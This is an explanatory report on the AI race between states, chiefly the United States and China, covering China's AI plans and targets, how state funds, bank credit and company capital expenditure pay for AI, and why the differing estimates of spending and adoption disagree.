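# The AI race between states: national plans, public spending and safety

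## What does it mean to say that states are racing in AI?

The term "AI race" commonly refers to the competition between governments, above all those of the United States and China, to lead in artificial intelligence (AI). Governments compete by publishing plans, spending public money, limiting what their companies may sell abroad, and changing their own rules. Private companies make most of the systems they compete over. South Korea, whose government wants the country to be one of the top three AI powers, also takes part, as do many smaller states that had no AI policy a few years ago.

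In a technology race, each side gains from being ahead and speeds up because it expects its rivals to. Two governments that each buy AI to shorten hospital waiting lists are not racing, even if both spend heavily in the same year. They begin to race when one spends more, or sooner, because of what it expects of the other. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a diagram of causes and effects in which an arms race can start once a government makes its adversary's relative AI power a focus of its decisions. Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned the diagram into a working simulation, so it describes how a race could begin but is not evidence that one has begun.

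A national AI plan is a government document that sets AI targets and assigns ministries, money or rules to reach them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, tracks the spread of such plans around the world. It notes that its data cover what governments have published, not how well they have carried it out. Public investment is money that a state spends, lends, guarantees or places in a fund. A billion dollars means something different in each case, because a grant is not repaid, a loan should be, a guarantee costs the state nothing unless the borrower defaults, and a stake in a fund may gain or lose value.

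Much of the money goes into compute, meaning the chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs), data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. A developer with enough GPUs can train a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others build many applications. OpenAI's GPT series and Alibaba's Qwen series are examples. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now. AI safety covers the work and rules that aim to prevent serious harm from AI, whether through accidents, misuse (such as a cyberattack) or people losing control of a system.

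### Three prizes

States that race in AI are competing for at least three things: the most capable models, the widest use of AI in the economy, and control of the chips and other supplies that AI depends on. A state can lead in one of these and be well behind in another. Officials in Washington still tend to speak of one race with a single winner, and Digital Watch's *AI race shows diverging paths for China and the US* describes the administration's AI Action Plan in those terms.

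American companies make the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines the results of many tests into a single capability score, found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released that April.

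Stanford HAI, by contrast, considers the gap "effectively closed". It reports that the two countries' models have traded the lead several times since early 2025 and that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in score can correspond to a lag of months. On Epoch AI's scale, OpenAI took about four months to gain some 2%, from o3 to GPT-5. Stanford HAI and Epoch AI do disagree on whether a Chinese model has ever matched the best American one. Stanford HAI says DeepSeek-R1 briefly did so in February 2025, while Epoch AI scores that model at 139.3 and OpenAI's o3-mini, released the same winter, at 141.0, with overlapping margins of error. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) put China's best models "several months or more" behind.

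The United States ranks 21st in AI use, with 31.3% of its working-age population using a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1%, though it has produced none of the frontier models on Epoch AI's index. Microsoft's earlier *Global AI adoption in 2025* states that a lead in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring broad adoption. South Korea gained more than any other country in the top 25 that quarter, rising from 30.7% to 37.1% and from 18th place to 16th. Microsoft links part of the country's earlier growth to the release of GPT-5, an American model with much better Korean, which suggests that a country can increase its AI use with another country's models.

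Microsoft calculates these shares from anonymised data sent by its software, adjusting for device markets, internet access and population. The measure counts people who used a chatbot or a similar tool, so it excludes industrial robots. This matters for China, which is outside Microsoft's top 25 but installs the most industrial robots, by Stanford HAI's count. The Chinese government particularly emphasises physical AI, which acts through machines such as robots and vehicles. Even within one industry, such as driverless cars, the country with the leading technology may not be the one that uses it most widely. Chan describes Tesla and Google's Waymo as the widely acknowledged leaders in the technology. Yet Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counts robotaxis in more than 20 Chinese cities and commercial service in only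 six American ones.

Control of supplies covers much more than chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* traces the supply chain from raw materials and energy through semiconductors, cloud services, models and networks to the devices people use. Taiwan has the strongest hold on one link of that chain, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan has no frontier model of its own and is 20th in Microsoft's ranking, at 31.8%. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and most of the chips in them come from TSMC. China is short of advanced chips, partly because of American export controls (government limits on selling certain goods abroad), but it has plenty of electricity. By Chan's figures, it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American AI companies warn that power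 is becoming a bottleneck.

### Why states want AI, and who pays for it

Governments expect growth from AI, but by different routes. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the United States as betting that frontier models will raise productivity greatly and soon. It describes China as making narrower investments across manufacturing and consumer businesses, and relying on fierce competition between firms to spread the gains through the economy.

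Armed forces also want AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the US Department of Defense asked for roughly $800 million for AI in its 2021 budget and $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the military, pressed for the increase by pointing to China, and both won several defence contracts. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. His warning may be correct, but it is weak evidence of what China spends because his company sells to the military.

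Governments also fear depending on other countries for AI. Many now speak of sovereign AI, meaning AI models and compute that a country controls itself. Clancy and Naugle compare this to air power, where a country that cannot build its own fighter aircraft always relies on a foreign supplier, and one that flies from a borrowed airfield may find it closed. But *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure every layer of AI for itself, however much it spends, and that the real choice is between forms of dependence. China has the same fear, and Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that its latest five-year plan seeks "self-reliant, controllable" inputs for AI.

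These motives imply different goals, so "winning" can call for opposite policies on who may use the best models. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* observes that a government which expects AI to bring decisive military advantage will want to build it first and guard access to it closely. It adds that if the value of AI is mainly economic, a lead brings benefits only once the technology has spread through the economy, and ideally through those of allies, which is hard to combine with strict secrecy.

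Companies pay for most of this, at least in the United States. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, and fourteen times as much private investment, $285.9 billion, in 2025 alone. Much of what the technology companies spend is capital expenditure (capex), which goes on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. When Chan testified, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend over $53 billion across three years. By comparison, the Genesis Mission, the US government's main programme of AI for science, had commitments of over $5 billion from more than 15 federal agencies by July 2026. That figure comes from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, whose appearance before Congress is reported in *US pushes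 AI science race against China* (2026).

Public and private spending are hard to compare because they serve different purposes. Companies invest where they expect customers, while governments can also pay for things that have no buyer yet, or keep a domestic chipmaker in business at a higher price because they do not trust the foreign supply. According to Chan, American companies have little reason to provide compute for universities. Public and private money also mix. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, for example, extends to several countries, including South Korea, through national partnerships.

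A government can also speed up AI without spending money, by loosening rules or granting permits faster. Chorzempa finds that the American and Chinese plans both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and differ most over the role of the state, with Washington concentrating on removing barriers and Beijing on active support. Comparing budgets alone would therefore understate what Washington does.

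### Main events, 2016 to December 2026

The US and Chinese governments now speak with some confidence about leading in AI. Meicen Sun of the University of Illinois, quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials worried about falling too far behind the United States. She now senses a belief that China could lead. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence" and rejected global regulation of it. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) compares his speech with one from July, in which Xi Jinping said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Both leaders were promoting their own policies, and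 their speeches are not evidence of what their governments spend or enforce.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | China adopts its New Generation AI Development Plan. | Chan |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China; further controls follow in 2023. | Chan |
| January 2025 | Trump rescinds earlier AI directives and makes American dominance in AI official policy. | Stanford HAI |
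| July 2025 | The White House releases its AI Action Plan. Three days later Premier Li Qiang presents a 13-point Chinese plan for global AI governance. | Stanford HAI |
| November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission under the Department of Energy. | Stanford HAI |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order to limit AI laws made by individual US states. | Stanford HAI |
| March 2026 | China's legislature passes the five-year plan for 2026–2030, with a promise of "extraordinary measures" for AI and other technologies. | MIT FutureTech |
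| November 2026 | Trump tells the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes global AI regulation. | The Daily Jagran |

### Two questions, and a test for the second

The order in which national plans appear does not show whether one prompted another. China published its AI governance plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan, but officials are unlikely to have written a 13-point plan in three days, and Beijing may well have had it ready for a conference that was already scheduled. Analysts disagree about how far governments are responding to each other and how far they are pursuing aims they would have had anyway.

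The other question is whether such plans shift priorities from safety to capability. Priorities have shifted if a government chooses less money for AI safety, weaker rules, shorter testing or later enforcement than it would have without the rivalry. Comparing its choices with the previous year's can be misleading. Suppose a state raises the budget of its AI testing body from $10 million to $12 million, but would have raised it to $20 million had it not feared falling behind. Its priorities have shifted even though safety spending rose. Conversely, a government may cut a rule for reasons unrelated to rivalry, such as that the rule did not work.

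Nobody can observe what a government would have done without a rival, so any finding that the race changed its policy rests on inference. The American order of December 2025 against state-level AI laws says that one purpose is to "enhance the United States' global AI dominance", which makes the race one of the official reasons. But an administration that dislikes regulation might have signed much the same order without a rival, and talk of dominance is a convenient way to defend a decision made for other reasons. Better evidence would be an earlier, stricter draft that officials dropped because of competition with China, or a comparable government under less competitive pressure that kept its rules.

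## What do China's AI plans require?

The Chinese government has set targets in its AI plans since 2017. The early targets concern China's scientific standing and the size of its AI industry, while those since 2025 mostly concern how widely people and companies use AI. The State Council (China's cabinet) and its ministries write the plans mainly for other officials. The plans seldom require a company to build a particular model. Companies still follow them closely because the plans indicate where contracts and cheap computing are likely to go.

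### The plans from 2017 to 2026

The State Council released its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the government already saw AI as "a new focus of international competition" and wanted a first-mover advantage for China. The plan openly lists the country's weaknesses, including a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It sets targets for three dates.

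| By | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

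A trillion yuan is about $150 billion at the exchange rate of late 2026. Officials can check the industry figures once they decide which companies to count, but whether China is "world-leading" depends on who judges and by which test. The State Council asked for annual and mid-term assessments, and it made a new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology responsible for carrying out the plan. That December the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued its own action plan for 2018–2020, also available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*. Since then, the State Council has continued to issue a broad document first, and the ministries have followed with narrower ones.

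"AI Plus" began as a phrase in the government's work report for 2024, according to Kong and Li of the National University of Singapore, Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*. It became a national programme in August 2025 with the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). Chinese officials call this kind of document "opinions", though it instructs every province and ministry. It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The main target is for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. (An agent is a program that carries out tasks of several steps with little supervision.)

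The State Council does not say whether its 70% target is a share of people, households, firms or devices sold. Its list of smart devices includes connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. If phones count toward the target, China could meet most of it as people replace their old phones, without any factory changing how it works.

The manufacturing plan is much more specific. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the ministry wrote with seven other departments and posted in January, has these targets for 2027:

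- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing, plus specialised models for every sector
- 1,000 industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical use cases in wide circulation
- 1,000 benchmark companies for others to learn from, and two or three with global influence

An appendix sets out plans for each industry. Steelmakers are to get models that monitor equipment and adjust production settings, and cement makers are to use AI to control their kilns and predict the cement's strength. These targets improve on those of 2017 because they are easy to count. But the totals are a poor measure of productivity, since a dataset counts toward them whether or not factories use it.

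The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 covers everything from farming to defence. Part Four of the Chinese text, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), has one chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, one on using digital and intelligent technology, and one on keeping the sector healthy and orderly. Writing for DigiChina, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the whole plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. In the same forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society highlights its practical measures. The government intends to explore building very large computing clusters, buy computing services itself, lower the cost of compute for smaller firms and assemble national collections of training data. Ben Murphy, who edits translations of Chinese policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds the plan "long on aspirations and short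 on specifics".

MIIT added a plan for the software industry on 20 October 2026. ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) gives two targets for 2028: AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies, and 100 flagship agent applications. Xinhua's *AI commercial application burgeoning all over China* (2026) reported in May that the government had promised such a plan.

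### How a central target reaches a company

The Communist Party sets the direction. The CCP Central Committee (2025) approved its priorities for the Five-Year Plan in October, and the legislature passed the detailed version five months later. AI Plus was already running by then, so the Five-Year Plan incorporated an existing programme and gave it more weight.

The State Council made the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, responsible for coordinating AI Plus. Within days of the programme's release, NDRC officials promised sector plans, clearer guidance and common standards, according to Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors*. The manufacturing plan came out about four months later. A plan for schools was out by April 2026, and its drafters cited the AI Plus opinions as one of their two starting points, as CSET's *"AI +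 Education" Action Plan* (2026) shows.

Provinces and cities write their own plans, and the State Council told them to adapt the programme to local conditions. Shanghai, for example, has issued an action plan for embodied AI, which is close to what others call physical AI. Local conditions vary widely. Kong and Li describe the Beijing region as strongest in research, the Yangtze delta around Shanghai in semiconductors and robots, and the area around Shenzhen in hardware. Central and western provinces have land and energy for data centres.

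Much of the practical work then happens at pilot bases, which are shared facilities where companies can test AI products in realistic conditions before selling them widely. More than 30 exist. In Jinan, in eastern China, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software. It plans 20 demonstration projects in areas such as product design and production control, and hopes other companies will copy what works. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), which describes the Jinan base, says such facilities make AI cheaper for companies to adopt but gives no figures for the savings.

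Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, explained at a press conference in November how the commission combines these parts, according to *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警，做好兜底性、普惠性社会保障*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The commission starts with individual uses of AI in dirty or dangerous work, such as mining and emergency rescue. It then sets up pilot bases for whole industries, where firms share problems and can share computing power and data. It supports both with general rules and guidance. The commission can also create demand directly. In May it said it would press state-owned companies to open valuable parts of their business to AI suppliers, according to *【ＡＩ】發改委：出台配套文件加快人工智能落地，加快建設具身智能訓練基礎設施*, from the Hong Kong financial site etnet.

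Local officials have strong reasons to meet targets that Beijing can count, which can waste money. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes in the DigiChina forum how local governments raced to build data centres to hit digitalisation targets. They often ignored whether the grid could supply the power or whether anyone wanted the computing. State-owned companies and government agencies made things worse by keeping their own small data centres, which scattered scarce AI chips across the country. Schaefer cites a state-backed think tank that puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. The new Five-Year Plan gives Beijing back some control over where data centres go. The manufacturing plan, issued by eight departments, also aims to prevent "rat race" competition, in which many firms crowd into the same business.

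Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management, also in that forum, argues that companies do what the state wants because public contracts and subsidies make it the cheapest option. Zhipu AI, for instance, adapted its models to Chinese-made chips before the government had finalised the plan, because it could hardly win large public contracts otherwise. Alibaba Cloud has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips. Sun's account is plausible, but the shortage of American chips would give these companies a reason to use Chinese ones even without the plan, so it is hard to tell how much the plan influenced them. Sun also asks what will happen if the technology the state subsidises turns out to be the wrong one, and he does not claim that the state has chosen well.

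### One target in Chongqing

A national target can change when a local government adopts it. Chongqing, a very large city in south-west China with the rank of a province, has included the national target for smart devices and agents in two plans. The city government's general office issued the first, its AI Plus action plan *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), in December 2025, less than four months after the State Council's opinions. That plan goes beyond Beijing's numbers. A longer plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), followed in July 2026 and matches them.

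| By | National target | Chongqing's target |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | None | Over 70% |
| 2027 | Over 70% | Over 80% |
| 2030 | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Chongqing thus promised to reach Beijing's figure a year early and exceed it by ten points in 2027. One likely reason is that a high target carries little risk for local officials. Publishing one makes them look ambitious immediately, and nobody can easily prove they missed it while the national measure is so vague. The city's large industrial base may also give it good reason for optimism.

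Chongqing's government sent both plans to its districts and counties with an instruction to carry them out. Its planning commission (重庆市发展和改革委员会) has circulated a draft plan, *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, with a section on continuous monitoring and evaluation, so officials intend to check progress. When Xinhua mentioned Chongqing in December 2026, it described the city's new plan and its interest in robots and agents, but did not say whether the city had reached the 70% it had promised for that year.

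In its July plan, Chongqing also aims for the core industries of its "intelligent economy" to exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030. That is a quarter of the 2030 target that the State Council's 2017 plan set for the whole country's core AI industry. Either the 2017 figure is badly out of date or Chongqing is counting many more companies as part of the industry.

### Does 80% of Chinese industry use AI?

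On 1 December 2026 Xinhua reported, citing the NDRC, that the "overall penetration rate" of AI in China's key industries had passed 80%. etnet's *【ＡＩ】發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%，「十五五」強化模型、算力等關鍵技術攻關* (2026) had reported the same NDRC figure on 7 July, so it doesn't measure progress in the second half of the year. MIIT has given a much lower number, saying that over 30% of large industrial firms use AI.

The two figures need not conflict. MIIT's is a share of firms, but Xinhua does not explain what the NDRC's is a share of, or which industries are "key". Suppose there are ten key industries with the same number of firms each, and 38% of firms in eight of them use AI while none in the other two do. AI has then reached 80% of the industries but about 30% of the firms. The NDRC may instead have counted firms, but only in industries where AI is already common. Without knowing the NDRC's method, readers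 cannot meaningfully subtract one figure from the other or treat the difference as a sign of rapid growth.

The 80% figure also doesn't show that China has met its 2027 AI Plus target early, because that target concerns devices and agents. *陸發改委：AI相關行業保持30%以上的高增長*, from the Taiwanese news site udn (聯合新聞網), reports another official figure of "over 30%", which the NDRC gave in July. That figure is for the growth of AI-related industries and doesn't measure how many firms use AI.

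MIIT's number is the most informative of these because it at least has a clear denominator. It is still a loose measure, since a firm might "use AI" throughout its production line or only to answer customers' emails. MIIT and its partner departments seem to have known they needed something better, as their January 2026 manufacturing plan included a system of metrics for monitoring AI use among the things they still had to set up.

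Counts of smart factories are more concrete. The government grades these factories from basic to flagship level. The state-run Global Times article *China's high AI penetration offers a new perspective on global industrial cooperation* reports that by 2025 China had over 35,000 at the basic level, more than 8,200 at the advanced level, over 500 at the next level and 15 flagships. By November 2026 the number of advanced factories had passed 10,000. Officials say these factories commonly use AI to inspect products, monitor production and diagnose faults. The figures suggest real growth, though a factory's grade does not show how much of its work depends on AI.

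China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) quotes Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, who says that manufacturers struggle to use AI on a large scale because they need very reliable systems and good data, production differs greatly between plants, and the cost is a barrier. He does not see the quality of the large models as the main obstacle. These difficulties would be mostly solved if 80% of industry had already adopted AI in any deep sense, so it is more likely that many companies have tried AI somewhere and fewer have changed how they work.

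### A drive for leadership or a programme of adoption?

Readers of the 15th Five-Year Plan disagree about what Beijing wants most. Some see a push for technological leadership. MIT FutureTech noted that the government promises "extraordinary measures". Triolo finds the plan more concerned with security than the last one and more explicit about ending China's dependence on others for critical technology. Chorzempa points to the plan's military metaphors and its talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition".

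Others find the plan cautious. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Chen (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". He finds this odd because Chinese companies had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models that month. According to Caixin's AI-generated digest of his article, one reason is fear of job losses, and state money favours industrial automation over cutting-edge research. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also says that Beijing is prioritising broad use of AI over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

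The competitive language is weaker evidence than it seems. The "extraordinary measures" also cover quantum technology and other fields. In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English version from a project on Chinese legal reform, the passage on strategic initiative is in the opening chapter, concerns China's development as a whole and doesn't mention AI. The 2017 plan was more direct and referred to seizing the initiative in international competition over AI specifically. Counting words doesn't settle the matter either, since the five-year plan mentions AI 52 times and Chen still finds it subdued.

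The numerical targets mostly support the second reading. The AI Plus opinions and the main text of the manufacturing plan set targets for devices, agents, datasets, use cases and companies. Neither sets a target for building the world's most capable model or a date for Chinese models to overtake American ones. This may partly reflect what is easy to count. A ministry can ask for 500 use cases, but it cannot sensibly ask for a scientific breakthrough by a given date. The state may also be funding frontier research without a headline target.

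Chips are an exception to the cautious reading. The eight departments want breakthroughs in high-end training chips, which developers need to build frontier models but few factories would need just to use AI. In May the NDRC said that it would steer Chinese models towards Chinese chips, so that the country controls both. Beijing therefore appears to be promoting the adoption of AI while working much more urgently to make the hardware at home. Before the plan was adopted, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, wrote in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that she expected the government to invest heavily in a third area, physical AI, including robots and brain-computer interfaces. She warned that such enthusiasm did not guarantee success.

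### What the plans say about general AI

Many American developers say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Chinese plans barely mention the idea. The 2017 targets include AI with "autonomous learning ability" by 2025 and breakthroughs in brain-inspired intelligence by 2030, but none mentions general or superhuman AI. The AI Plus opinions do not mention AGI. The "general-purpose" models in the manufacturing plan are the kind of foundation models that companies already sell.

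One short passage in the 15th Five-Year Plan encourages researchers to explore ways of developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). Translators disagree about what this term means. Triolo renders it as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose AI", because the Chinese term refers to the range of things a system can do and does not imply a human-like mind. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) takes it to mean AGI and calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

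On either translation, the government is asking for exploration and has set no deadline. Costigan notes that the government left the term out of its 2026 work report, which covers a single year, and concludes that officials regard general AI as worth pursuing but not urgent. She finds nothing in the plan about AI that surpasses people. Chinese companies can still aim higher than their government. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI.

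## How does China pay for its AI drive, and how much does it spend?

Chinese companies pay for most of the country's AI build-out with profits, bank loans and share sales. The state provides capital for young companies, steers bank lending and offers cheap electricity, and it owns some of the largest buyers of AI equipment. Estimates of the total vary because each covers a different part of this spending. For 2025 they range from about $10 billion, which counts only venture capital, to $98 billion for all AI capital expenditure.

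### Public budgets and guidance funds

China's 2025 budget allotted 1.24 trillion yuan to science and technology, 95.9 billion more than in 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). This covers every field of science, and the share that goes to AI is unknown.

Guidance funds are harder to track. These are state-backed investment funds that use public money to draw other investors into favoured industries. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* cites a count of 2,178 such funds in China by the end of 2024, with 7.7 trillion yuan in committed capital. Investors have promised this money but may have paid in much less. The count also includes funds for ordinary infrastructure, and without them commitments were 6.44 trillion yuan against a target of 10.39 trillion. Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related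 firms between 2000 and 2023.

Wang also gives the size of the main national funds:

| Fund | Launched | Committed capital | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fund, first phase | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| Chip fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | The same |
| Chip fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
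| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Young AI companies, from computing to robots |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 billion yuan | AI, chips, quantum technology, biopharmaceuticals and others |

The chip fund's three phases total 687 billion yuan, more than eleven times the AI fund. The finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank supplied most of that money. The boundary between chip and AI funding is not strict, however. Caixin Global (2026) reported in May that the chip fund's third phase had been invited to join a financing round for DeepSeek, which makes AI models.

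There is little evidence of how much these funds have paid out. The venture fund's regional branches have signed more than 25 deals across all their sectors, but Wang gives no total value. Still, state money matters to start-ups. In 2024, when private fundraising was at its lowest in almost a decade, state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money going into Chinese venture funds.

### How 100 billion yuan becomes a trillion

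The national venture fund shows how an announced total can exceed the public money behind it. National funds rarely invest in companies directly, and this one puts its money into three regional funds, covering the Beijing area, the Yangtze delta and the Greater Bay Area around Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Each has registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan. The regional funds invest in smaller funds, usually run by private venture capitalists, and other investors add money along the way. The government wants the national fund to attract a trillion yuan of regional and private capital over its lifetime.

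These three announcements add up to about 1.2 trillion yuan, of which the national fund's 100 billion is roughly 8%. That total counts some money more than once, because the regional funds contain money from the national fund and from the investors it is meant to attract.

Provinces, cities and state-owned companies invest too, so the public share is larger than Beijing's. Suppose a small fund raises 5 billion yuan, with 1 billion from a regional fund, 1.5 billion from a city government and 2.5 billion from private investors. Up to half of the money is public, though Beijing may have supplied less than a fifth. Wang says such funds nominally run for 15 to 20 years, and a trillion yuan over 20 years is 50 billion a year for all the favoured industries together.

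In China, much of the risk of a venture investment falls on the company and its founder, rather than on the fund's investors, who would normally bear the loss if the company failed. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's stake with interest if it misses a target, such as listing on a stock exchange by a set date. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Funds have begun to pursue founders' own assets, and founders who can't pay may be put on a national blacklist of debtors. Listing deadlines also became harder to meet in November 2026, when the authorities temporarily halted new listings while share prices were falling, according to Sinification's *Economic Digest October 2026* (2026).

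Local officials change posts every three to five years and want visible results before they move, so they often require companies to invest locally in return for funding. As a result, money that Beijing meant for long-term research can end up in short-term projects that suit one city.

### Cheap credit, cheap power and state-owned buyers

China's large state banks also lend to technology companies on government instructions. Paul Triolo reports in DigiChina that some major banks want to increase their loans to innovative companies by around 30%. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. That total covers all technology, not just AI, and measures outstanding loans, not new spending in one year.

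Rhodium Group's *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) finds that banks are lending a growing share of their money to state-owned companies and a shrinking share to private ones. Local state companies, including those that local governments set up to borrow on their behalf, can press banks for lower rates. A city can therefore probably finance a computing centre more easily than a private AI start-up can borrow the same sum. If the borrower defaults, the bank loses money first, and the state may have to rescue the bank.

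The state's telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, build data centres and rent out computing. They were the second-largest group of AI server buyers in 2025, after internet companies, according to an industry report covered by udn's *靠智能算力趕超* (2026). Chinese buyers spent 253 billion yuan on AI servers that year, of which internet companies spent 170 billion. The five largest groups accounted for 90.5% of the market, so the other four (telecom operators, government bodies, data-centre companies and finance) spent about 59 billion yuan together. Government bodies ranked behind the telecom operators, so they spent at most about 30 billion yuan in their own name. These are sales figures, so they are better evidence of actual spending than the size of a fund.

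Local governments offer smaller subsidies, which are scattered across many budgets and hard to total. Shenzhen, for example, has a 10-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics. Some cities issue compute vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for rented computing. 陳韋廷 reports in *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍* that the industry ministry has promised a national policy with 16 measures to make computing affordable for small firms. The promise did not include a budget.

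Cheap power can be worth more than a grant. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that is close to Beijing and has low electricity prices, had about 1.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity online in 2025. *全国500座智算中心*, from the business blog 赛格大道 (2026), puts the city's capacity at 12.5 gigawatts by June 2026. That figure includes planned sites, which the 2025 figure does not, and this accounts for part of the apparent tenfold growth.

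### What companies spend themselves

Large internet companies spend far more than the national AI fund. Tencent invested 53 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as the fund has to spend over its whole lifetime. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March. Both figures come from BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, and include investment outside AI.

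This spending now exceeds the cash these companies earn. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan on capital investment in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after this investment, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in that half-year. Chinese AI companies cover the shortfall mostly by taking bank loans and issuing shares, so lenders and shareholders carry much of the risk. The big cloud companies still have large cash reserves, as Caixin Global (2026) noted in September.

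ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is among the largest spenders, and its spending is among the hardest to measure because it publishes no accounts. Early reports put its 2026 capital expenditure at 160 billion yuan, and later ones put it at up to $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan). The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year* (2026) notes that sources disagree on whether ByteDance has decided on the higher figure or it is only a possibility.

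### Why the estimates differ

The estimates below differ because they include different things. The lowest comes from PitchBook (2026), which tracks venture capital. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports figures from the rating agency Moody's for leading technology companies. The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* cites an estimate by Bank of America's analysts of AI investment across the whole country. The highest figure, reported in The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026), comes from a team linked to the think tank China Finance 40 Forum.

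| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook | $10.5 billion | $9.1 billion by 12 April | Venture capital deals in AI |
| Moody's, in Crowdfund Insider | $65 billion | $140 billion | Capital expenditure of leading technology companies |
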